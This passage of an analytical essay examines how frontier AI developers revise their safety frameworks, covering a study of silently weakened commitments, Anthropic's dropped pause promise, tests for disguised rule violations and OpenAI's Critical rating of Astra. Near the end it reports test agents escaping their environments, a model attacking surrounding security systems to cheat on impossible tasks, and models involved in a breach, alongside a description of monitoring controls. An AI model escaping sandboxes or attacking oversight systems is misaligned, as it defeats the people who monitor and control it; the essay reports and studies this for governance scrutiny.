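On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, compared with 62 per cent of additions and 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Outright removals were among the least visible changes, with 23 of 31 silent.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* by what she called structural secrecy. In a specialised organisation, people in each part see only their own work, so nobody sees how far the whole has drifted. If this also happens when a framework is revised, the people who write the changelog describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and miss individual commitments that changed. This would explain why so many changes were partially announced, but it gives no reason for weakenings to be less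 visible than strengthenings.

The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the formal structure it displays separate from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits this explanation better, but does not infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. Changelog writers may simply be proud of the new instruments they worked on.

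The case for decoupling looks weaker on the lenient reading, where 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. This may reflect tact, or a habit of describing every change as "updated" or "refined".

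On the strict reading, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but this result is also less solid than it looks because some of the comparisons involve very few strengthenings. OpenAI's revision had only two. Anthropic's version 3.0 had four, and the gap was small, with 77 per cent of weakenings silent compared with 75 per cent of strengthenings. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, in which 60 per cent of strengthenings were silent, compared with 45 per cent of weakenings. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is one of the clearest examples of weakenings being less visible. All six were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings, even though the revision made the framework stricter overall.

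Legal caution may also play a part. Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and a company worried about this might hesitate to publish a list of promises it had weakened. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it's impossible to tell from the public record what a changelog's writers had in mind.

### How reliable the coding is

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, using the codebook, each pair of frameworks and the developer's account. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows. The same model later recoded all the rows three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, and fresh instances of the model coded those rows again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models independently coded a sample of 50 rows.

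No person other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. All the models came from Anthropic, whose revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes with an account. Agreement between the models is good evidence that they applied the codebook consistently, but they could share misreadings.

The two extra models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Agreement on that last question was about 0.6 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The measure's inventor recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. On the sampled rows, the two models' labels gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's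 58.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu's re-examination, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The estimate of how often developers leave out a change entirely is therefore less certain than the estimate of how often they fail to make its direction clear.

Some codes will look debatable to careful readers. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delete model weights in certain circumstances. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 and didn't mention deletion in the announcement post. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced, then changed the code to announced because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing commitments of this general kind with more realistic ones.

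Zhu also had no comparable figures for revisions of other regulated standards, such as aviation or banking rules, so there is no benchmark for a normal rate. The study allows only a rough comparison before and after 1 January 2026, when a California law requiring developers to justify material changes took effect. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. With so few revisions, the comparison can't show what effect the law had.

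### Why weaker text is not a measure of lost safety

A count of weakened commitments gives each one the same weight. Microsoft's longer interval between discussions of its framework counts once, and so does Meta's decision to allow the release of high-risk models with mitigations, though most people would consider Meta's change far more important.

Some changes that Zhu coded as weakenings, such as Anthropic's new assessment schedule, may not reduce safety. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably better on relevant tests, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements to a model. It replaced this with a Risk Report every three to six months. The new schedule may produce assessments more often, but a fourfold increase no longer triggers one.

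The rule for mixed changes also raises the count of weakened commitments. Developers both strengthened and weakened 54 of the 306 altered commitments, and all 54 count as weakened. One is Meta's revised rule on high-risk models, which allows release but also requires strong additional evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. Without the mixed changes, the share of weakenings would still be 70 per cent, so the mixed changes don't explain the overall pattern.

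Counting weakenings also penalises developers that promised the most. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, far more than any other company, partly because its frameworks contained many commitments and it revised them often. A company with a short, vague framework has little to weaken. Cohere, whose framework Stelling and colleagues scored lowest, does not appear in the count because it has published only one version.

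Changing a framework's text does not necessarily change what a company does. Stelling and colleagues stress that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. Google DeepMind's three councils may still meet, although its framework no longer names them. Companies can also fall short of commitments that remain in the text. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share such results.

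A developer can keep a commitment to the letter and still protect no one. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. Removing such a threshold would count as a weakening, even though it would reduce safety very little. Companies hold most of the evidence needed to estimate how much safety a revision lost, especially which tests and safeguards they stopped using and how much harm these had been preventing.

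## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic made the change openly, with its Board's approval and a long published explanation, so the dispute is mainly about whether it should have made the change and what it owed to people who had believed the promise.

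### What Anthropic promised

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Scaling means training more capable models, largely by using more computing power. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger once pointed out to a critic that the sentence was in large bold type on the second page, in an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

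By May 2025 the promise had become longer and more qualified. In the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The detailed rules set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

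1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.
2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would not train other models that were at least as capable. If a model in training caught up, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

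The pause in training was narrower than it appears in the summary, because it depended only on protecting the model weights from theft. Anthropic could resume training once the weights were secure, even if it still lacked safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's more demanding promises concerned future models. It would define the safeguards for each higher threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic had already decided that the safeguards for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research must include at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. If such a model was ready before the security was, Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for a long time.

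### The exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's commitment to pause always allowed exceptions based on what other developers did. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version. By version 2.2, the exception was a footnote to the amendment clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall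 danger, including that from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic adopted this competitor clause about six months before OpenAI adopted its own. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor.

The footnote supports the company's defenders because it made every safeguard requirement conditional in principle. But Anthropic put the unqualified promise at the front of the document and the exception at the bottom of page 13. The exception also described a response to a particular rival's conduct. A reader of both passages could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would hold back unless something alarming happened elsewhere.

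### What changed in version 3.0

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic explains publicly whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| If safeguards are late | Interim measures, withdrawal of the model, a pause in training | Delay only in two situations defined by what competitors do |
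| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by state-level attackers | Protection required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Protection recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that might pursue goals of their own | A case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A strong argument recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic reports on the risk |

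Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next. It recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that neither their users nor their own staff, including the chief executive, could use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aims to promote the recommended standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

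Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if competitors did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy without explaining why.

In return, Anthropic added the Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and some external review. The Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which Williams and Freund consider a real advance, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside has access to it. External review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. No model met that test in February, although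 Anthropic was already piloting external review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements.

The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as effectively as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic judged its own success, and reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system and comparing its findings with those from recent bounties. A public target can evidently lead a company to do safety work without the threat of a pause, at least when the company already thinks it can probably reach the target.

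### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

Anthropic also gave three reasons why its old policy would become harder to follow. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others that the danger was real. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest of its five security levels was not currently achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

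Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models became this capable, but its promise did not depend on that. As late as version 2.2, the company wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it warned that the stronger safeguards might not be achievable. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name only by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. It considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

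### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. He concedes that readers could easily take the old policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and he holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression. But he says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. In his view, none of these aims required an unbreakable promise.

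Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well at ASL-3. Protecting a model against misuse takes cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a published requirement helped to get that cooperation. He thinks the incentives went wrong at the next level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development or slowing it drastically, perhaps for years. Staff could do little with a target that far out of reach.

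Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that the commitment put Anthropic under enormous pressure when it tested its models, because finding that one had crossed a higher threshold would have forced the company to stop or slow down at great cost. He doesn't believe that the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure and wanted it gone. This is a serious problem for any rule that lets the company that would have to pause decide whether the conditions for a pause have been met. One remedy is to remove the pause, and another is to let somebody else decide. Anthropic has taken only a small step towards the second, since external reviewers can criticise its conclusions but cannot overrule them.

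Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic would be right to pause alone, but he has little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance. He expects that a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also rejects the suggestion that a company can revise such a policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, and it took a year. That year of internal argument and the considerable public anger that followed are the best available evidence of how difficult an amendment is for Anthropic. The company still preferred amending the policy to keeping a requirement that might have stopped its work for years.

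### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic did not violate its commitment in the narrow sense, because it changed the rule before any model put it to the test. Critics reply that its employees had told people the rule would hold. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models against state-backed hackers.

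The exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces shows how firmly some employees spoke. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic had not read the document. After version 3.0 came out, he explained that he had meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. His comment can be read that way, since he was answering a complaint about clarity. But he also told the critic that Anthropic "commits to pausing", which most people would take as a statement of what the company would do.

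Other commenters accepted that the policy would change, but they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more while keeping its commitment to stop if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky answers that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. The text of the policy supports him, since Anthropic had always reserved the power to amend it. But the critics have a good case that Anthropic let people believe the commitment to stop would remain.

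Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic broke important promises but gives it credit for doing so openly. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he writes, and he especially prefers it to changing the text just before a release. Neither he nor Habryka, who calls the old policy unworkable, thinks that Anthropic should have kept the promise merely because it had made it. Both still want the company to lose trust for breaking it. As part of this, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic should now say that it "intends" to do what is in its policy and stop calling the contents commitments.

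Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version and became more positive as they studied it. They consider three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind;
- keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came;
- drop the promise openly and add other measures.

They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. That temptation remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. But the procedure has improved, because the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report in which that argument plays a major role.

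They also see drawbacks. A developer that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but one that publishes a report admitting unacceptable risk and then deploys the model anyway will probably attract less. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments and leave out the Risk Reports. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. They would have liked more promises that place little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

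### Whether the feared situation had arisen

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It also did not claim that any rival had met the conditions in the old footnote. Karnofsky said at the time that he didn't think the catastrophic risk from existing AI systems was high.

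Anthropic therefore amended its rule in advance. Karnofsky gives two good reasons for not waiting. The old rule was already distorting the company's plans and risk assessments, and a last-minute amendment would have looked like an excuse. He also doubts that invoking the footnote would have alarmed anyone, and expects that other companies would have learned they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

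But the footnote in the old policy already covered much of what Anthropic feared. It required Anthropic to show that a particular rival was being reckless before lowering its safeguards, and then to announce publicly how dangerous the situation was. Anthropic no longer has to make that case. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. This is true in a close race, though Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead.

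### Whether any safeguard got weaker

Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. In that respect, headlines about Anthropic abandoning its safety commitments were exaggerated.

Anthropic weakened its obligations for future models and removed the consequence for failing to protect existing ones. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to withdraw a model if it found that the model's ASL-3 protections were inadequate and could not fix them with interim measures. In version 3.0, it promises to keep the protections strong but sets no rule for what happens if they fail. Of the four elements of an if-then commitment, it therefore keeps the safeguard but not the consequence. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if the protections failed.

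The loss of the future obligations is harder to assess. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic was never going to stop for years to build security that could withstand state attackers, the company has given up a commitment it would not have kept. Williams and Freund also thought a real pause was unlikely. But Karnofsky credits the old policy with making staff work harder on ASL-3, and a promise can have that effect even if nobody is certain the company will keep it.

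### Who had relied on the promise

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to advocate voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that Anthropic had also used its commitments to attract investors.

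Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, answered each point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Who may have relied on the promise | Thomas's reply |
|---|---|
| Critics who held back | He expects that this happened, but thinks Hubinger's comment is a bad example |
| Recruits | The policy "definitely played some role", though talk of not pushing the frontier of AI mattered more |
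| Governments | The aim was to get such commitments into law, and he asked how they had made regulation less likely |
| Investors | No comment, except that one early funding round came well before the policy |

Thomas acknowledged that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Because his admission comes from inside the company, it is stronger evidence than the recollections of the company's opponents, at least on recruitment.

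There is less evidence about particular people. One commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. Ruben Bloom, another critic, reports that employees justified working at Anthropic to him first by saying that it would not push the frontier and later by pointing to the policy. This shows that employees used the promise as an argument, but not that anyone acted on it. Habryka makes the largest claim, that roughly 60 per cent of the AI safety community's talent and money went into plans built on tests and conditional commitments. Other researchers disputed his figure, and much of that work would be useful even without a promise from Anthropic.

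Some people never believed the promise. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he had never placed the slightest credence in the policy, so he did not feel betrayed. People who thought the promise was empty can't have relied on it, but this doesn't help those who trusted the company more. Anthropic benefited from their trust in 2023 and 2024 and changed the promise in 2026, before it became hard to keep. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this order of events, which would make people more sceptical of the next company that makes such a promise, even if every reason for the change was sound.

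### From version 3.1 to the November delay

Anthropic has not restored the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued five weeks later, added the sentence saying that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its competitor commitments don't cover. The changelog describes the revisions as mostly clarifications, which is fair, since Anthropic was always free to consider a pause and the new sentence doesn't oblige it to do more.

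Later versions adjusted the oversight that was supposed to compensate for dropping the commitment to pause. In version 3.2 Anthropic strengthened the Trust's role in external review, and in version 3.3 it revised the threshold for novel biological weapons. In version 3.4 it committed to disclosing each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, but it also let fewer employees see the full text. All regular staff with ordinary clearance used to receive it, whereas Anthropic is now only required to share it with 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material, but it had previously described employees who could read the full report as a check on misleading redactions. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

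By then, Anthropic had already paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November, saying it was meant to let safety and security keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its latest model is delayed by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, and that he also urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training.

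The delay weakens the claim that a developer in a race would lose too much by slowing down alone. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. But both interruptions were short, and Karnofsky predicted only that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Anthropic's six-week delay may not be long enough, and its cost is unclear. Anthropic loses revenue while it waits, but its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

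In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it when they see signs of trouble. Anthropic was willing to do so in November. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before ending such a delay, but now Amodei can end it in January if he is satisfied.

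## Telling a justified revision from a disguised violation

Anthropic defended version 3.0 partly by arguing that its old rule had not worked as intended. Research on workplace safety supports revising rules for that reason. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, a two-part review by Andrew Hale and David Borys (2013), compares two views of safety rules. In the first, experts design the rules from above, and managers treat any violation as bad behaviour to be stamped out. In the second, workers keep adapting the rules to situations that no designer foresaw, and adapting them well is part of being competent. Hale and Borys draw on both views. They want organisations to write rules down and enforce the good ones, but they consider monitoring central. Managers should find out how people use a rule and why they depart from it, and then enforce it, rewrite it or scrap it.

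By this standard, a safety framework that stayed the same for three years would be a bad sign, because nobody gets the rules for a new technology right the first time.

The argument applies to AI developers only in part. A shunter who breaks an unworkable rule risks his own life, so his opinion that the rule is wrong deserves some trust. A developer that drops an unworkable safeguard earns money sooner, and other people bear most of the risk. Workplaces also provide better feedback on rules. Shunters coupled wagons every day and learned from accidents which rules mattered. A developer that monitors its own rules will keep seeing the burden of a safeguard against catastrophe, but may never see it prevent anything.

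### Six tests for a revision

A revision is a disguised violation, roughly, if the developer changes a rule because it wants to do something the rule forbids, and not because it has learned that the rule is wrong. Outsiders can't observe the developer's reasons directly, but they can check six things:

- direction, meaning whether the revision loosens or tightens what the developer must do;
- timing, meaning how soon the developer does something that the new text permits;
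- evidence, meaning whether the developer has learned something new about the rule;
- disclosure, meaning whether the developer told people what it changed and which way;
- approval, meaning whether someone with nothing to gain agreed to the change;
- the old text, meaning whether the developer's act would have broken it.

Loosening a rule can be justified. If British Rail had written an exception for wagons with short couplings, it would have loosened its rule and probably saved lives. Tightening rules doesn't prove good faith either, because a developer can add a strict rule about something it never planned to do and loosen a more important one in the same revision.

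Critics often look at timing first, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much it tells them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases a major model every 60 days. A revision made for unrelated reasons then has an 8 in 60 chance, about 13 per cent, of falling in the eight days before a release. Suppose also that an opportunistic revision falls in that window 80 per cent of the time, which makes it six times as likely as an unrelated one to show this timing. An observer who started out 20 per cent suspicious should become 60 per cent suspicious:

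$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.8}{8/60}=\frac{6}{4},\qquad \frac{6}{6+4}=0.6$$

If the developer released a model every 30 days, coincidences would be twice as common and the figure would be about 43 per cent. Coincidences are probably even more common in practice, because a company has the most reason to read its own rules closely just before a release. A developer that knows people compare revision dates with release dates can also revise its rules months earlier.

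The test closest to what Hale and Borys have in mind is whether the developer has good evidence against the rule. It has such evidence if it learns that a safeguard doesn't work, that a test measures the wrong thing, or that a cheaper measure gives the same protection. Learning that the rule will delay a release is not good evidence against it. Even good evidence may support a smaller change than the one the developer makes. The developer also decides where to look, and if it reviews only the rules that get in its way, it will find faults only in those.

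A company can be open about a bad revision, for instance by announcing that it is dropping a safeguard to beat a rival. Failing to announce a revision is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. In Zhu's study, developers did not clearly announce about half of the changes that made their commitments stricter, which they had no obvious reason to hide.

Approval by someone with no stake in a revision is valuable because that person can reject a poor excuse for it. But the approver usually depends on the developer for information and may not know enough to challenge it. Hale and Borys want the people who use a rule to help write it, since they know how it works in practice. In an AI company, those people are mostly engineers whose shares may gain value from an early release, so the people who understand a rule best often benefit most from loosening it.

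The most direct test is to compare what the developer did after the revision with the earlier text. If the earlier text allowed the act, there was no violation to disguise. If it forbade the act, then the revision permitted something previously prohibited, but so does every useful correction, as British Rail's exception would have done. The test therefore shows which revisions need explaining, but not which have a good explanation. Outsiders can't apply it if the old text was vague or if only the company knows the facts. Nor can anyone apply it when a developer has loosened a rule early and hasn't yet acted under the new one.

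These tests shouldn't carry equal weight. If the old text allowed the act, the other tests hardly matter. If it forbade the act, convincing evidence that the rule was wrong should outweigh bad timing, and full disclosure doesn't make up for a lack of evidence.

### Three days late, three months longer

When Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The revision extended the interval to six months.

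The breach came before the amendment, and Anthropic didn't use the new deadline to excuse it. It listed the late tests among the cases where it had failed to meet the full letter of its policy. Outsiders know about the breach only because Anthropic disclosed it, so it is hard to call the revision a disguise. It is less clear whether the lateness was a violation in the narrow sense. Anthropic says the delay let its teams refine how they drew out the models' abilities. This suggests that somebody chose to run late to get better tests, but the teams may have overrun and then made good use of the time, in which case the lateness was an error.

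Anthropic did have evidence that the rule was flawed. A hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, so a tight deadline can defeat its own purpose, and the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. But this doesn't explain the size of the change. Anthropic doubled the time allowed when the teams had needed about 3 per cent more. A two-week grace period would have been more than four times as long as the overrun.

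Anthropic said that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality work. It could fairly add that a team under pressure needs more extra time than the few days by which it misses a deadline. But a danger could also go unnoticed for longer. If better tools or additional training gave a model a dangerous ability just after one round of tests, the next scheduled round might be six months away instead of three.

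The company concluded from its first year that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. Better tracking alone might have prevented the late tests. A developer that extended every deadline it missed would eventually have no meaningful deadlines. But a single extension, announced together with the breach that prompted it, looks more like an ordinary correction that went further than necessary.

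### The insider footnote

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required it to protect model weights from many kinds of thieves, with exceptions listed in a footnote. Until May 2025, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means very capable staff working for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. That month, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer covered a skilled employee who wanted to sell the weights for money.

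Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected within days that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He wasn't sure how much weaker they were, because the new exclusion depended on whether an employee had access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic hadn't said how many employees did. If the number was large, he argued, the change could also weaken protection against outside criminals, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

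Anthropic called the revision minor. As Greenblatt summarised its reasoning, the main danger ASL-3 was meant to address is amateurs getting help with weapons, and theft of the weights contributes little to that danger. The argument is coherent, since few such amateurs will have a skilled accomplice inside Anthropic. But it doesn't seem to rest on anything the company had just learned. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that included an insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights. It had also revised its policy on 31 March 2025, 44 days before version 2.2, and its log for that date lists changes to capability thresholds but none to the treatment of insiders.

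These dates are consistent with both Greenblatt's suspicion and a more innocent explanation. A company about to activate a security standard for the first time should check every line against its actual defences. If it finds that a footnote commits it to protection that no company could provide against its own most trusted engineers, it should correct the text before claiming to meet the standard. If it finds only that its defences aren't ready, it should delay the release. In either case, the company would discover the problem shortly before the release, and if it chose to amend the standard, it would do so at about the same time.

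The old text could help settle the matter if outsiders knew how good Anthropic's defences were on 22 May. If they could already stop a sophisticated insider, the release would have complied with version 2.1 without any change to the footnote. Otherwise, it would have broken version 2.1, and Anthropic needed the amendment to release the model within its own rules. Anthropic's public log doesn't show whether the defences were good enough.

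Anthropic posted a redline, which a company trying to hide the change would have been unlikely to do, although a change to a footnote is easy to miss even in a redline. The timing and the lack of apparent new evidence make this the most suspicious of Anthropic's smaller revisions, but they don't show that Opus 4 would have broken the earlier rule.

### Astra and the unwritten Critical standard

OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models did not specify the required safeguards. When the company published the rule in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold for cyberattack sounded extremely high. Sixteen months later, however, OpenAI needed the missing safeguard standard.

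Even before OpenAI announced its findings about Astra, outsiders were asking whether the halt applied. The newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system had taken part in the Hugging Face breach. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought the models looked Critical. One was Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, which had already challenged OpenAI's compliance over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnson conceded that the definition of Critical left room for dispute. It requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

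That phrase appears in only one of the threshold's two alternative conditions. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Under this condition, the severity of the flaws wouldn't matter, though people could still argue about whether Hugging Face was hardened or the attack was novel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to either model in the breach.

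When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet its new security controls. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that these steps followed the framework's rules and that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin also noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, in tests for which the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards.

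The framework partly supports OpenAI. It requires the halt when a model has Critical abilities. If the company only forecasts that a model will reach that level, section 4.4 requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt. So OpenAI could keep working on Astra as long as it only suspected that the model was Critical.

But OpenAI also decides when a suspicion becomes a finding. It took 25 days to decide, and during that time it built and described the safeguards that would satisfy the condition for lifting a halt. On 28 August, it restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post. OpenAI apparently reads its framework to mean that the halt rule never took effect.

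OpenAI had honest reasons for the wait. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training and built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. It also stopped a good deal of work. A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

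The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its work from the internet more strictly, and monitored all of Astra's activity involving tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An Astra model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely.

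OpenAI also published several encouraging results. In one test, a model faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say what result would have been bad enough to stop the release. On 9 September, it added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

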